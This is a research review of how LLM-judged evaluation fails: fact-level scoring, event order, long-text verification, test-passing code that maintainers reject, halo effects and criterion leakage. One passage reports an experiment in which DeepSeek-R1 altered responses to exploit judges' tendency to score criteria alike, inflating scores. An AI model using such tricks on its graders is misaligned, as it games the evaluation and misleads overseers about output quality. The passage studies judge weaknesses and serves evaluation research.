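A biography with 40 facts scores 75% if Wikipedia supports 30 of them. On biographies of 183 people, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, which led to an automatic version with an error below 2%.

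The formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the same assumptions. Like Zhang's candidate split, the score also doesn't penalize omissions, so a biography that contains only one fact gets 100% if that fact is true.

Even at this stage, the checks were not entirely local. Min and colleagues found that some facts depended on earlier ones that were unsupported. If a biography invents a prize, for example, it makes little sense to check who presented it. And in a sample of 30 facts marked unsupported, they could identify seven of the errors only by reading a whole Wikipedia page, often because the page didn't mention something it should have if the fact were true.

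### True facts about different people

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) challenged the further assumption that a text made of factual claims is itself factual. They asked a Llama 2 model for a biography of Dick Hanley, and it wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer named Dick Hanley, and the death year is that of another Dick Hanley, who was in American football. Wikipedia supports every fact in the biography, so its FActScore is 100%, even though the biography merges the two men into one who never existed.

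To see how often this happens, they collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. They gave models five retrieved passages per name and asked for a biography. Their repaired score, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the real person who best matches each group and checks the whole group against that person's page alone. People applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models.

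| Model | Each fact checked separately | Facts grouped by person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scores higher than Tulu when the facts are checked separately, but lower when they are checked in groups. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, while Tulu was better at distinguishing between the people. When GPT-3.5 grouped the facts in an automatic version of the check, Llama's score dropped by only 8.9 points, compared with 16.4 when human annotators did the check.

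The repair works because the researchers knew what kind of fault to look for. They acknowledge that it would not catch a sentence claiming that Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first. A more careful splitter could keep the causal link as a third claim to check, but only because the sentence states it.

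### True events in a misleading order

A story can suggest a cause without stating one. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of a woman named Amy, whose partner Mike was violent towards her. They broke up, and she later went out with John. If a summary puts her outing with John before the violence, Amy seems to have provoked it, although every event happened.

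The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 source texts, taken from TV transcripts and books, with a correct summary of each. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events. The researchers shuffled the events, and the model rewrote them as a smooth story, adding one event at a time as if it came next. They made four false versions of each summary, which differ in the share of event pairs that are out of order. The hardest level has 5–15% of pairs out of order, and the easiest has 80–90%. For example, five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events puts 10% of the pairs out of order, which falls in the hardest level.

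The figures below are AUC-ROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen correct summary higher than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, whole text | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.8% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
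| GPT-4o mini, whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

GPT-4o mini did no better than guessing when it checked facts separately, but its accuracy was about 14 points higher, at 64%, when it read the whole text. The comparison is fairly clean because the model and the summaries were the same. But 64% is still poor, and the model missed many of the lies even when it read the whole text. The smallest Qwen model gained nothing from reading the whole text, and accuracy rose steadily with size in that family. This is a problem for weak judges, because catching the faults that local checks miss takes a stronger model.

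DoveScore is the repair that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates events from lasting descriptions, such as the fact that an octopus has three hearts, and checks each one against the source. It then compares the order of the correct events in the summary with their order in the source:

DoveScore = a × (share of events correct) × (order score) + (1 − a) × (share of descriptions correct)

Here, a is the share of facts that are events, and the order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs out of order. The repair raises the performance of local checking to just above that of the same model reading the whole text.

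The formula may explain why the hardest lies remain hard to detect. Suppose a summary consists of five events and no descriptions. Swapping two neighbouring events can reverse the meaning of the story, but it only lowers the score from 1 to 0.9. If the judge wrongly rejects one event in a faithful summary, that summary scores 0.8 and ranks below the one with the swapped events.

A model wrote all the lies, and two annotators checked a sample of 200. Nearly all of those 200 changed the story's meaning while keeping its events intact, so the lies seem well constructed. But people trying to deceive may lie differently, and a current frontier model might detect these lies much more easily than GPT-4o mini did.

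### Errors that splitting adds

Splitting a text can damage the claims themselves as well as lose the links between them. Some earlier studies had found that splitting improves fact-checking and others that it makes it worse, so Hu, Long and Wang (2024) examined the question in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. Later findings have also been mixed.

Splitting a claim can help because a judge of the whole claim can overlook one false part among several true ones. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh evidence against the third, so that a model accepts the whole claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same error when the splitter left a statement with several parts unsplit. But splitting doesn't prevent this error if the final verdict follows the majority of the parts, because two true parts still outnumber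 the false one. *CREDENCE* mentions a majority rule in one place, but elsewhere describes a rule that rejects the claim if any part is false.

Splitting a text into claims need not do much harm if it is done carefully. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 split segments that found problems in 11. Five slightly changed the meaning, three were not fully split, two used a word such as "it" with nothing to refer to, and one gave an uninformative claim. Correcting these problems changed the scores of the 11 segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120.

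The evidence supplied with each part may matter more than the part's wording. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims into parts raised F1, a measure of accuracy, by 0.06 on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence. The gain was negligible when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim. On another dataset, splitting without matched evidence lowered F1 by 0.07. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting also hurt the checking of numerical claims, mainly because some subquestions led the model into side issues. In *MiniCheck* (2024), GPT-4 did about equally well with and without splitting, but splitting cost two to four times as much.

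One fix is to include the necessary context in each claim. In the Hanley biography, the claim would have to be "Dick Hanley, the swimmer born in 1936, died in 1970", which a judge with Wikipedia could reject. Replacing "he" with "Dick Hanley" would not be enough, because both men have that name. But, as with the rewritten proofs, whoever adds the context must first read the whole paragraph.

### Reading the whole book

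Checking even a single claim can require reading the whole text. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduces NoCha, a benchmark built from 67 books, nearly all recent novels. People who had read the books wrote pairs of claims about the same event or character, one true and one false. A model receives the entire book and judges one claim at a time, and it gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, and always answering "true" scores zero.

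GPT-4o did best of the models tested, judging both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs. No open model beat random guessing. Other readers of the same books agreed with 148 of 152 labels on single claims, which would mean getting about 95% of pairs right if their mistakes were independent. The models also gave inaccurate explanations for many of their correct verdicts, so reading a judge's explanations would not be a reliable way to audit it here.

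For 121 pairs, annotators recorded how much of the book a judge needs:

| What the judge needs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% |
| One longer passage | 39.7% |
| The whole book | 47.9% |

The models averaged 59.8% on pairs that depend on one or two sentences and 41.6% on pairs that need the whole book. The first figure comes from only about 15 pairs, but one would expect lower scores on pairs that need the whole book.

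Karpinska and colleagues also tested whether a judge could work from excerpts. Instead of the whole book, they gave GPT-4o the most relevant passages found by a search method, averaging 285 words each. It got 28.2% of pairs right with five excerpts, hardly better than guessing, and 49.7% with 50. On the pairs that allow a fair comparison, it got 51.0% right with 50 excerpts and 58.2% with the full book. Fifty excerpts never covered more than 39% of a book, so the model could do nearly as well on much less text, but only after the search had gathered passages from many places.

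With a NoCha claim, the judge at least knows what to look for. Judging whether a story is consistent is harder, because the contradiction could be anywhere. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) tests this by planting plot holes in stories that people wrote. For example, a character might lose a key in the first chapter and open the door with it in the last. The leading models of the time struggled however much reasoning they were allowed, and did considerably worse on longer stories. The paper also found plot holes more often in language models' writing than in the human originals, over 50% more often in summaries and over 100% more often in generated stories.

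These models are from 2024 and 2025, and today's are probably better at reading long texts. But a judge that reads the whole text may still miss a contradiction in it, so a developer who adds a holistic verdict to catch what a rubric misses should first test the judge on faults of this kind.

### Patches that pass their tests

Programmers have long relied on a form of local checking, the automated test, which runs part of a program and compares the result with the expected one. A set of tests works like a rubric in which every criterion must pass, except that a computer applies the criteria without misreading them. So if code passes all its tests and is still bad, the tests must have left something out.

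Suppose an online shop has one function that calculates a delivery time in hours and another that displays delivery times in days. Each function passes its own tests, but together they display a 48-hour delivery as 48 days. A test that runs both functions would catch this, but somebody has to think of writing it.

*Research Update* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared tests with human review. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions and found that none was ready to merge, or add to the project, without changes.

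Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, two had other quality problems, and one didn't implement the task correctly. METR estimated that each would take 26 minutes to fix on average, while the original tasks took people 1.3 hours. The sample is small, and the reviewers didn't work on the projects.

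The later study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), is much stronger. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores code by running tests. The maintainers weren't told where a patch came from. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with half the human acceptance rate scores 50%.

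After that correction, the models' scores were still 24 points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when tests did, and maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes successfully half the time. It was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers, but both estimates are rough because the tasks don't vary much in length.

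The tests seemed to rarely reject valid patches. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one of those issues. The sample was small and not random, but if it is typical, most of the tests' errors are accepting invalid patches.

Taken together, the two studies found four kinds of fault that tests missed:

- **Wrong behaviour:** the code doesn't solve the problem in a situation that no test covers.
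- **Damage elsewhere:** the code solves the problem but breaks another part of the project.
- **Poor quality:** the code works but is verbose, hard to maintain or at odds with the project's conventions.
- **Missing material:** the code comes without its own tests or documentation. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests in 2026, so that study understates this fault.

The maintainers' verdicts are also an imperfect standard, since the maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that had previously been accepted. They also worked without the automated checks they normally use. The models got one attempt, while a human programmer would get comments and try again. METR suspects that better instructions could fix many of the problems, which is plausible for conventions that a project has written down.

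### What one more criterion can capture

A judge can check for many of these faults locally once somebody names the parts to compare. "The violence comes before the outing" is an easy check for a judge who has the source, and so is "both functions give the delivery time in hours", because the judge only has to compare two passages.

If the location of a contradiction is unknown, a checker has to compare every pair of facts, and the number of pairs grows quickly as facts are added. A biography with 40 facts has 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. A model could check them all, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of consistent pairs, it would raise about eight false alarms on a text with no contradictions. Checking pairs would also miss some contradictions. "Anna arrived before Ben", "Ben arrived before Carl" and "Carl arrived before Anna" are consistent two at a time but can't all be true. Checking every group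 of three facts would take 9,880 checks.

| Property | One added criterion can capture it if | It needs a reading of the whole if |
|---|---|---|
| Facts belong to the same person | The writer knows which name is ambiguous | Any name could be ambiguous |
| Events are in the right order | The source gives the order of the key events | The order is right but the choice of events misleads |
| Passages agree | The writer names the passages | The contradiction could be anywhere or involve many passages |
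| Parts of a program work together | A test can run the known connection | The change affects code that nobody thought of |
| Code fits the project | The project has a written rule | Maintainers rely on unwritten judgment |

For programs, a computer can often do some of the work in the right-hand column by running all of a project's existing tests after every change, but there is no equivalent for prose.

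A text can also mislead through emphasis. Suppose the loan memo states the exit fee correctly, but only in an appendix, after three pages about the monthly saving. Its figures are right, no two passages conflict, and it would pass a criterion that requires it to mention the fee. To catch the fault, a judge has to work out what the firm would believe after reading the memo and whether that belief is true. Writing that question as a single criterion would not make it easier to answer.

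## Does an overall impression leak into the verdicts on single criteria?

A judge has to read the whole loan memo to notice that it misleads, but doing so also leaves an overall impression that may affect verdicts on unrelated criteria. Because of this halo effect, a clear, confident memo might get credit for accurate figures even though the judge barely checked them. Rao and Callison-Burch cite Thorndike (1920) and Cooper (1981) for evidence of the effect in human raters. They also cite several studies of related effects in language models, including Stureborg and colleagues (2024) on anchoring between scores and Feuer and colleagues (2025) on scores that collapse into a single factor.

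A verdict can also depend on the text, evidence or score of another criterion. This is called cross-criterion leakage. Judging each criterion in a separate call should prevent it, because the judge never sees the other criteria. Separate calls may not prevent the halo effect, because the judge still reads the whole output each time.

### Why similar scores don't prove a halo

If a judge gives an essay similar scores for argument, evidence and grammar, the scores may be accurate. People who argue well often write good sentences too, so even a perfect judge's scores would be correlated.

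In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and human experts rated the same news summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. Most of the correlations between these qualities were higher in GPT-3.5's scores than in the experts'. The summaries' real quality alone can't explain the difference, since both rated the same texts. Random errors in the human ratings might explain some of it, because they would lower the correlations in the experts' scores.

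Two other observations are harder to explain as noise. GPT-3.5's scores for one quality sometimes matched the experts' scores for a different quality better than their scores for the same quality. When the model was prompted only about fluency, its written analysis also covered other qualities.

Hu and colleagues then tested this more directly by damaging one quality of a text and seeing which scores fell. They designed 18 kinds of edit and applied them to 1,000 texts. Spelling mistakes, for example, should lower the scores for grammar and for fluency, which includes grammar, but not the score for how much information a summary contains. Deleting a sentence should lower the information score but not the other two. The models they tested, including GPT-4, confused the criteria. This method avoids the problem with correlations because the rest of the text stays the same, but it relies on each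 edit damaging only the intended quality. GPT-4 wrote the edits, and people checked them.

### Taking real quality out of the scores

Educational researchers have a statistical way to look for a halo without editing anything. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies it to 12 models from four providers. The study covers 2,377 student essays, including 1,400 in English and 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination. The main halo results come from the ENEM essays. Each model scored an essay on five competencies in a single call, each from 0 to 200.

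The first step is to predict every score. If P(k) is the chance that a judge gives a score in category k, the prediction comes from:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = essay quality − judge severity − competency difficulty − repeat effect − threshold for category k

The repeat effect allows for differences between the three times each judge scored an essay. A residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 for grammar and 80 for argument, but the judge gives 160 and 120, both residuals are +40. On another essay, both might be −40. If the residuals keep rising and falling together, something other than the essay's estimated quality seems to be affecting both scores. Sunkavalli measures halo as the average correlation between residuals over the ten pairs of competencies.

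This adjustment lowered the average correlations between the judges' scores for different competencies from a range of .48 to .79 to a range of .15 to .49, with a mean of .26. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had the lowest residual halo, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest. So real quality accounted for much, but not all, of the original similarity.

One weakness of the adjustment is that it estimates an essay's quality from the same scores. If every judge overrates an essay because it is fluent, the model will overestimate the essay's quality, and the shared halo will disappear from the residuals. If one judge correctly spots that an essay is worse than the others think, that judge's scores can be lower than predicted on every competency, which looks like a halo. The model also gives each essay a single quality estimate, so if two competencies draw on the same skill, a writer's real strength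 in that skill can remain in both residuals.

### Are language models worse than people?

Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli registered a comparison between the judges and trained human raters. The Brazilian corpus doesn't identify its human raters, so the comparison used people who had scored separate traits in two sets of English essays. The judges' mean halo had to exceed the human average of .148 by more than .10, and it cleared that threshold by .016. In a later check, 11 of the models scored the same traits on the same English essays as the people, and all the scores were analysed together.

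| Comparison | Halo in language models | Halo in trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Registered: models on Brazilian essays, people on English essays | .15 to .49, mean .26 | .00 to .07 on one set, .26 on the other |
| Later check, first English set | .07 to .36, median .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Later check, second English set | .27 to .58, median .37 | .53 and .59 |

In the later check, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters on either set, and on the first set no model exceeded the other rater either. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that the models show more halo than trained people, and calls the question unresolved. The check was also not registered in advance. Sunkavalli ran it after a reviewer objected to the first comparison, and acknowledges that the opposite result in that comparison might not have prompted a check.

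The human halo figures rose from .00–.26 in the first analysis to .36–.59 in the second, though the raters and essays were the same. The quality estimates may explain this. In the first analysis, they depended only on the human scores, so they followed the human raters closely. In the second, they drew on 11 models and only two people, so a person who disagreed with the models about an essay would have residuals in the same direction on every trait. The second analysis may therefore overstate human halo as much as the first understated it. A halo figure is hard to interpret without knowing whose scores went into the quality estimates.

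### When the other criteria are in view

Leakage between criteria is easier to test, because the researcher can keep the output and the criterion fixed and change only whether other criteria are judged at the same time. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) does this on HealthBench conversations with up to ten criteria each. Four models judged each criterion in a separate call and then all the criteria together. The paper also compares both sets of verdicts with GPT-4.1's.

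| Judge | Same verdict in both modes | Matches GPT-4.1, criteria separate | Matches GPT-4.1, criteria together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 83.0% | 81.5% |

Even Qwen3-32B gave the same full set of verdicts in both modes for only 36% of conversations. Chance variation explains little of this, since every model's results matched at least 98% of the time when it repeated the same evaluation. On a set of research questions scored from 0 to 4, the average difference between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Adding criteria from unrelated conversations also changed its scores, and the full set stayed the same for only 20% of answers.

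Not all of these changes are halo effects, because a halo should pull scores together and judging criteria together can also push them apart. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave an answer about business ethics 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it judged them separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factual support when it judged them together.

A verdict that changes when a judge sees the criteria together is not necessarily worse. The two smallest judges matched GPT-4.1 more often when they saw the criteria together, while the two larger ones matched it slightly less often. GPT-4.1 is an imperfect standard, but the result gives no reason to assume that separate verdicts are always more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch found that showing newer models the whole rubric changed their accuracy very little.

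The order of the criteria also affects their scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models score stories on six criteria and news summaries on four. Each prompt listed all the criteria and asked for scores without explanations. They rotated and reversed the list so that every criterion appeared equally often in every position. In 58 of 60 combinations of model and criterion, the score depended significantly on the criterion's position. The average gap between a criterion's highest- and lowest-scoring positions was 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model and the texts, and the largest gap was 0.80.

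An order effect could have more than one cause. A judge's score for coherence might influence the score for relevance that it writes next, or the judge might give higher scores near the top of a list. Averaging over several orders helps in either case. For GPT-OSS-20B on the stories, it raised the correlation with human scores from .20 to .29. However, the improvement was significant in only half of the 12 combinations of judge and text type. Randomly chosen orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

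Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, tested for the halo effect itself, which they call criteria entanglement. They had DeepSeek-R1 alter responses to exploit a judge's tendency to give similar scores on different criteria, without changing what the responses meant. In creative writing, 19–38% of the alterations raised the score by a set amount across five judges, while 4–19% of unaltered responses gained that much. Every judge was affected, though some alterations may have worked because they improved the writing.

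The effect was weaker in role-playing dialogues, at 9–28% compared with 4–15% for unaltered responses, and GPT-4o mini showed no effect. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to the scoring method, which assesses each dimension independently and deducts points for specific faults. That explanation would support the case for concrete criteria, but the two tasks also differ in subject and in how large an increase counts as a success.

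### Earlier scores in the prompt

Some systems include an earlier verdict in the prompt for a later one, for example when a writer revises an output after it fails. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects eight judges, using 20 fixed texts. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, the researchers also told the judge that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. They chose that score at random between 0 and 3.99 on a five-point scale, below the pass mark of 4.

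The extra information lowered the average score for all eight judges, though for Llama-3.1-8B the drop was too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell the most, by 0.71 points, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its acceptance rate by 14 percentage points.

The exact value of the prior score may not have mattered much. In a few combinations of judge and task, adding information about a prior score changed the judge's scores markedly, but changing the prior score from one low value to another made comparatively little difference. The judge may have been responding to the report of an earlier failure. That would be reasonable if the report were true, and the judge wasn't told that the score was random. Because the prior score was for an earlier attempt at the task, this experiment doesn't measure anchoring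 between criteria, but it does show that separate calls aren't independent if a system copies old verdicts into new prompts. In a test on one combination of judge and task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to disregard the information reduced the effect.

### How much separate calls help

The best direct evidence that separate calls reduce the halo effect comes from Sunkavalli's study. Six of the cheaper models rescored 125 of the Brazilian essays with one call for each competency. Median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six models improved. If these correlations roughly reflect how similar the errors are, the five scores would be worth about three independent checks instead of about two.

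Sunkavalli added this exploratory test after the registered study. It included none of the more expensive models, and the judges had to return scores with almost no room for reasoning. It also measured halo rather than accuracy. Scores can become less alike because the judge separates the qualities better or because it makes more unrelated mistakes.

Li and colleagues found a trade-off of this kind. They gave judges role-playing dialogues containing up to 20 distinct problems, each linked to a narrow criterion. When the judges considered all the dimensions together, they never found more than about 15 problems, however many there were. Judging one dimension at a time removed that limit, but the judges then reported one or two problems even in dialogues that had none. If an output had to pass every criterion, these false alarms would cause nearly all faultless outputs to fail.

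A developer who can't make a separate call for each criterion could train the judge to behave as if each were judged separately. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* presents SARA, a method in which the judge writes an analysis of every criterion in one response. A slowly updated copy of the judge then processes each criterion's analysis without the other criteria, and training moves the judge towards the copy's predictions. For Qwen3-8B, the share of research answers that got identical scores whether the criteria were judged together or separately rose from 22% to 59%. But on HealthBench, its joint verdicts matched GPT-4.1's 73.1% of the time, down from 77.3%. The training made the judge more consistent with its separate verdicts, which in this case were less accurate than its original joint ones.

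### What separate calls leave in place

A judge that checks the exit fee in a separate call still sees the memo's confident opening, clean formatting and persuasive conclusion. If the style affects its verdict on the fee, it can affect the next 19 verdicts in the same way. Hu and colleagues asked about one quality at a time and still found that the model confused it with others, and the halo effect remained when Sunkavalli used separate calls.

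Vague criteria probably make this leakage worse. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, argue that when a criterion is underspecified, a model may rely on surface features such as fluency or promotional language. They recommend describing concretely what each score means, as researchers do for human raters. A judge has much more room to reward a rigorous tone when checking "The analysis is rigorous" than when checking "The memo states the exit fee as 4,500."

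Hiding the rest of the output would remove more of the impression. A developer could give the judge only the sentence about the fee, or have another model restate the claim in plain words. This works for local properties, but the judge then can't see that an appendix contradicts the sentence or that the memo mentions the fee only after three pages about savings. Criteria like these require the whole text, so the judge can't avoid forming an impression of it.

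Separate calls are also unlikely to change how severe a judge is. In Sunkavalli's study, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Brazilian essays an average of 30 points above the human reference on a scale of 0 to 1,000, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. Yet their correlations with the human scores were similar, at .50 and .53. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Correcting its average severity with 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10%, but it then wrongly passed another 16%. Averaging scores over repeated calls made them more consistent but not more accurate.

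How strictly a judge scores can also depend on how the question is asked. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, some judges became much stricter and others more lenient on the same essays. A pass mark that works for holistic judging may therefore be too high or too low for a rubric, even with the same judge.

The surest way to find out whether an overall impression affects verdicts under a particular rubric is to edit an output, as Hu and colleagues did. A developer could make the memo's prose clumsier without changing its figures, to see whether style affects the verdicts on those figures. Changing one figure and leaving the prose alone would show whether the judge is reading the figure at all.

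### When the impression is right

An overall impression is evidence about the output, and sometimes it's better evidence than the judge's reading of a difficult passage. Suppose good outputs meet 90% of the criteria and poor ones meet 40%. A judge that goes only by the relevant passage is right 80% of the time. If it reads a passage in a good output and thinks the criterion is unmet, the chance that the criterion is in fact met is:

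(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

The judge would be more accurate if it ignored its own reading and passed the criterion. It would be most accurate if it passed every criterion for every good output, which would make it right 90% of the time.

| What the judge is reading | Right if it goes by the passage | Right if it passes whatever looks good |
|---|---|---|
| A good output | 80% | 90% |
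| A poor output that looks good | 80% | 40% |

With a share p of good-looking outputs that are actually good, going by the impression is more accurate when:

0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) > 0.8

This requires p to be above 0.8, so the impression helps only if more than four in five of the outputs that look good are actually good. A weaker judge would have difficulty determining whether this holds for a stronger model, because nearly all of the stronger model's outputs may look good to the judge.

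Going by the overall impression raises the judge's average accuracy, but the judge then catches none of the unmet criteria in a good output, compared with 80% when it goes by the passage. The writer can no longer use its verdicts to see what to fix. The judge's errors also become more alike. If a poor output with 20 criteria looks good, the judge passes about 12 criteria that it should fail, while a judge that went by the passages would make about four mistakes, some of them wrong passes and some wrong fails.

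Some of the results above are consistent with this. The small judges that came closer to GPT-4.1 when they saw all the criteria together may have been using the other criteria to reach verdicts they couldn't reach from one criterion alone. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that in research on human raters, seeing earlier scores can help when individual ratings are noisy. *LLM-Rubric* predicted people's satisfaction better when it kept the judge's overall answer alongside the eight specific ones.

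*LLM-Rubric* also suggests asking for the overall impression as a separate item, so that it doesn't alter the other verdicts, and letting the combination rule set its weight. The judge checks each criterion in its own call and gives an overall verdict in another call that contains none of the earlier results. If an output passes every criterion but gets a poor overall verdict, a person can look into why. The rubric may have missed something, as the original loan rubric did, or the judge may have disliked the style. A judge that adjusts its verdicts on the criteria to fit its impression will rarely produce the disagreement that would prompt someone to look.

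## Do human experts judge better by criteria or by the whole?

Psychologists compared overall judgments with scores on separate criteria decades before anyone used a language model as a judge. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which experts and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as how well graduate students would do, and found that the formulas were more accurate. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that even a crude formula can beat the experts.

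One of Dawes's examples is graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's average rating of a student correlated .19 with the faculty's later ratings of that student. A regression formula using the student's test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college reached .38. Putting the three numbers on a common scale and weighting them equally gave .48. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, but Dawes's other examples follow a similar pattern. The table gives correlations with the true outcome.

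| Prediction | Average judge | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades, predicted by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| First-year grades, predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
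| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Value of an ellipse, from its size, shape and shade | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not reported |

Researchers imitated a judge by fitting a formula to the judge's own predictions. In all five cases the formula beat the judge it copied, probably because it applied the judge's weights the same way every time. Researchers also tried formulas with weights of random size, set so that each variable counted in the right direction. Knowing the direction was enough to match or beat the average judge.

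Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing and recording the relevant information but bad at combining it. This supports part of the case for rubrics, because a rubric uses a formula to combine the information.

His argument, however, holds only if a higher value on each variable predicts a better outcome regardless of the other variables. Good grades are a good sign in any applicant, but a clear recommendation improves the loan memo only if the advice is sound. A simple sum ignores this dependency.

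### Adding up is not splitting

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. Each study compared a formula with experts who had the same information, and sometimes more. The table gives the average correlation of each with the outcome.

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
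|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Promotion and advancement | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| University grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results | .47 | .46 |

For job performance, the formula accounts for about 19% of the variation between people and the experts' judgments about 8%. Under the strictest correction for overfitting, the formula no longer predicts better than the experts for two of the five outcomes, but the experts don't predict better than the formula for any of them.

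The experts received much of their information as test scores, grades and similar records, so these studies mainly tested who should combine it. They don't show that an expert judges one criterion more accurately than the whole.

Dawes describes a study by Einhorn (1972) in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. A formula using the recorded features did predict survival, though Dawes doesn't say how well. The doctors had recorded useful information that their overall ratings didn't reflect.

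Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, had people give convention talks either one overall rating or a rating on each of five criteria. Raters agreed more with each other when using separate criteria in four of six sessions, significantly so in three. In a second experiment, with posters, the difference was in the same direction but not significant.

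Two raters can agree more on a score combined from five ratings than on a single overall rating, even if each of the five is just as hard to make, because combining them cancels some of the random error in each. The study also measured agreement, not accuracy.

In a follow-up, *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (2010), Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues tested people's ratings of colleges against their own choices between pairs of colleges. Participants rated the colleges both overall and on separate criteria. The separate ratings matched the choices better than the overall ratings did for a set of 10 colleges, but not for a set of 60. Participants in all three of the paper's experiments still preferred to give overall ratings.

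### The case for judging the whole

Educational researchers have studied the same choice in marking. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby for the main advantages of rubrics. A rubric gives a documented reason for each score and limits what markers attend to, which can help them agree.

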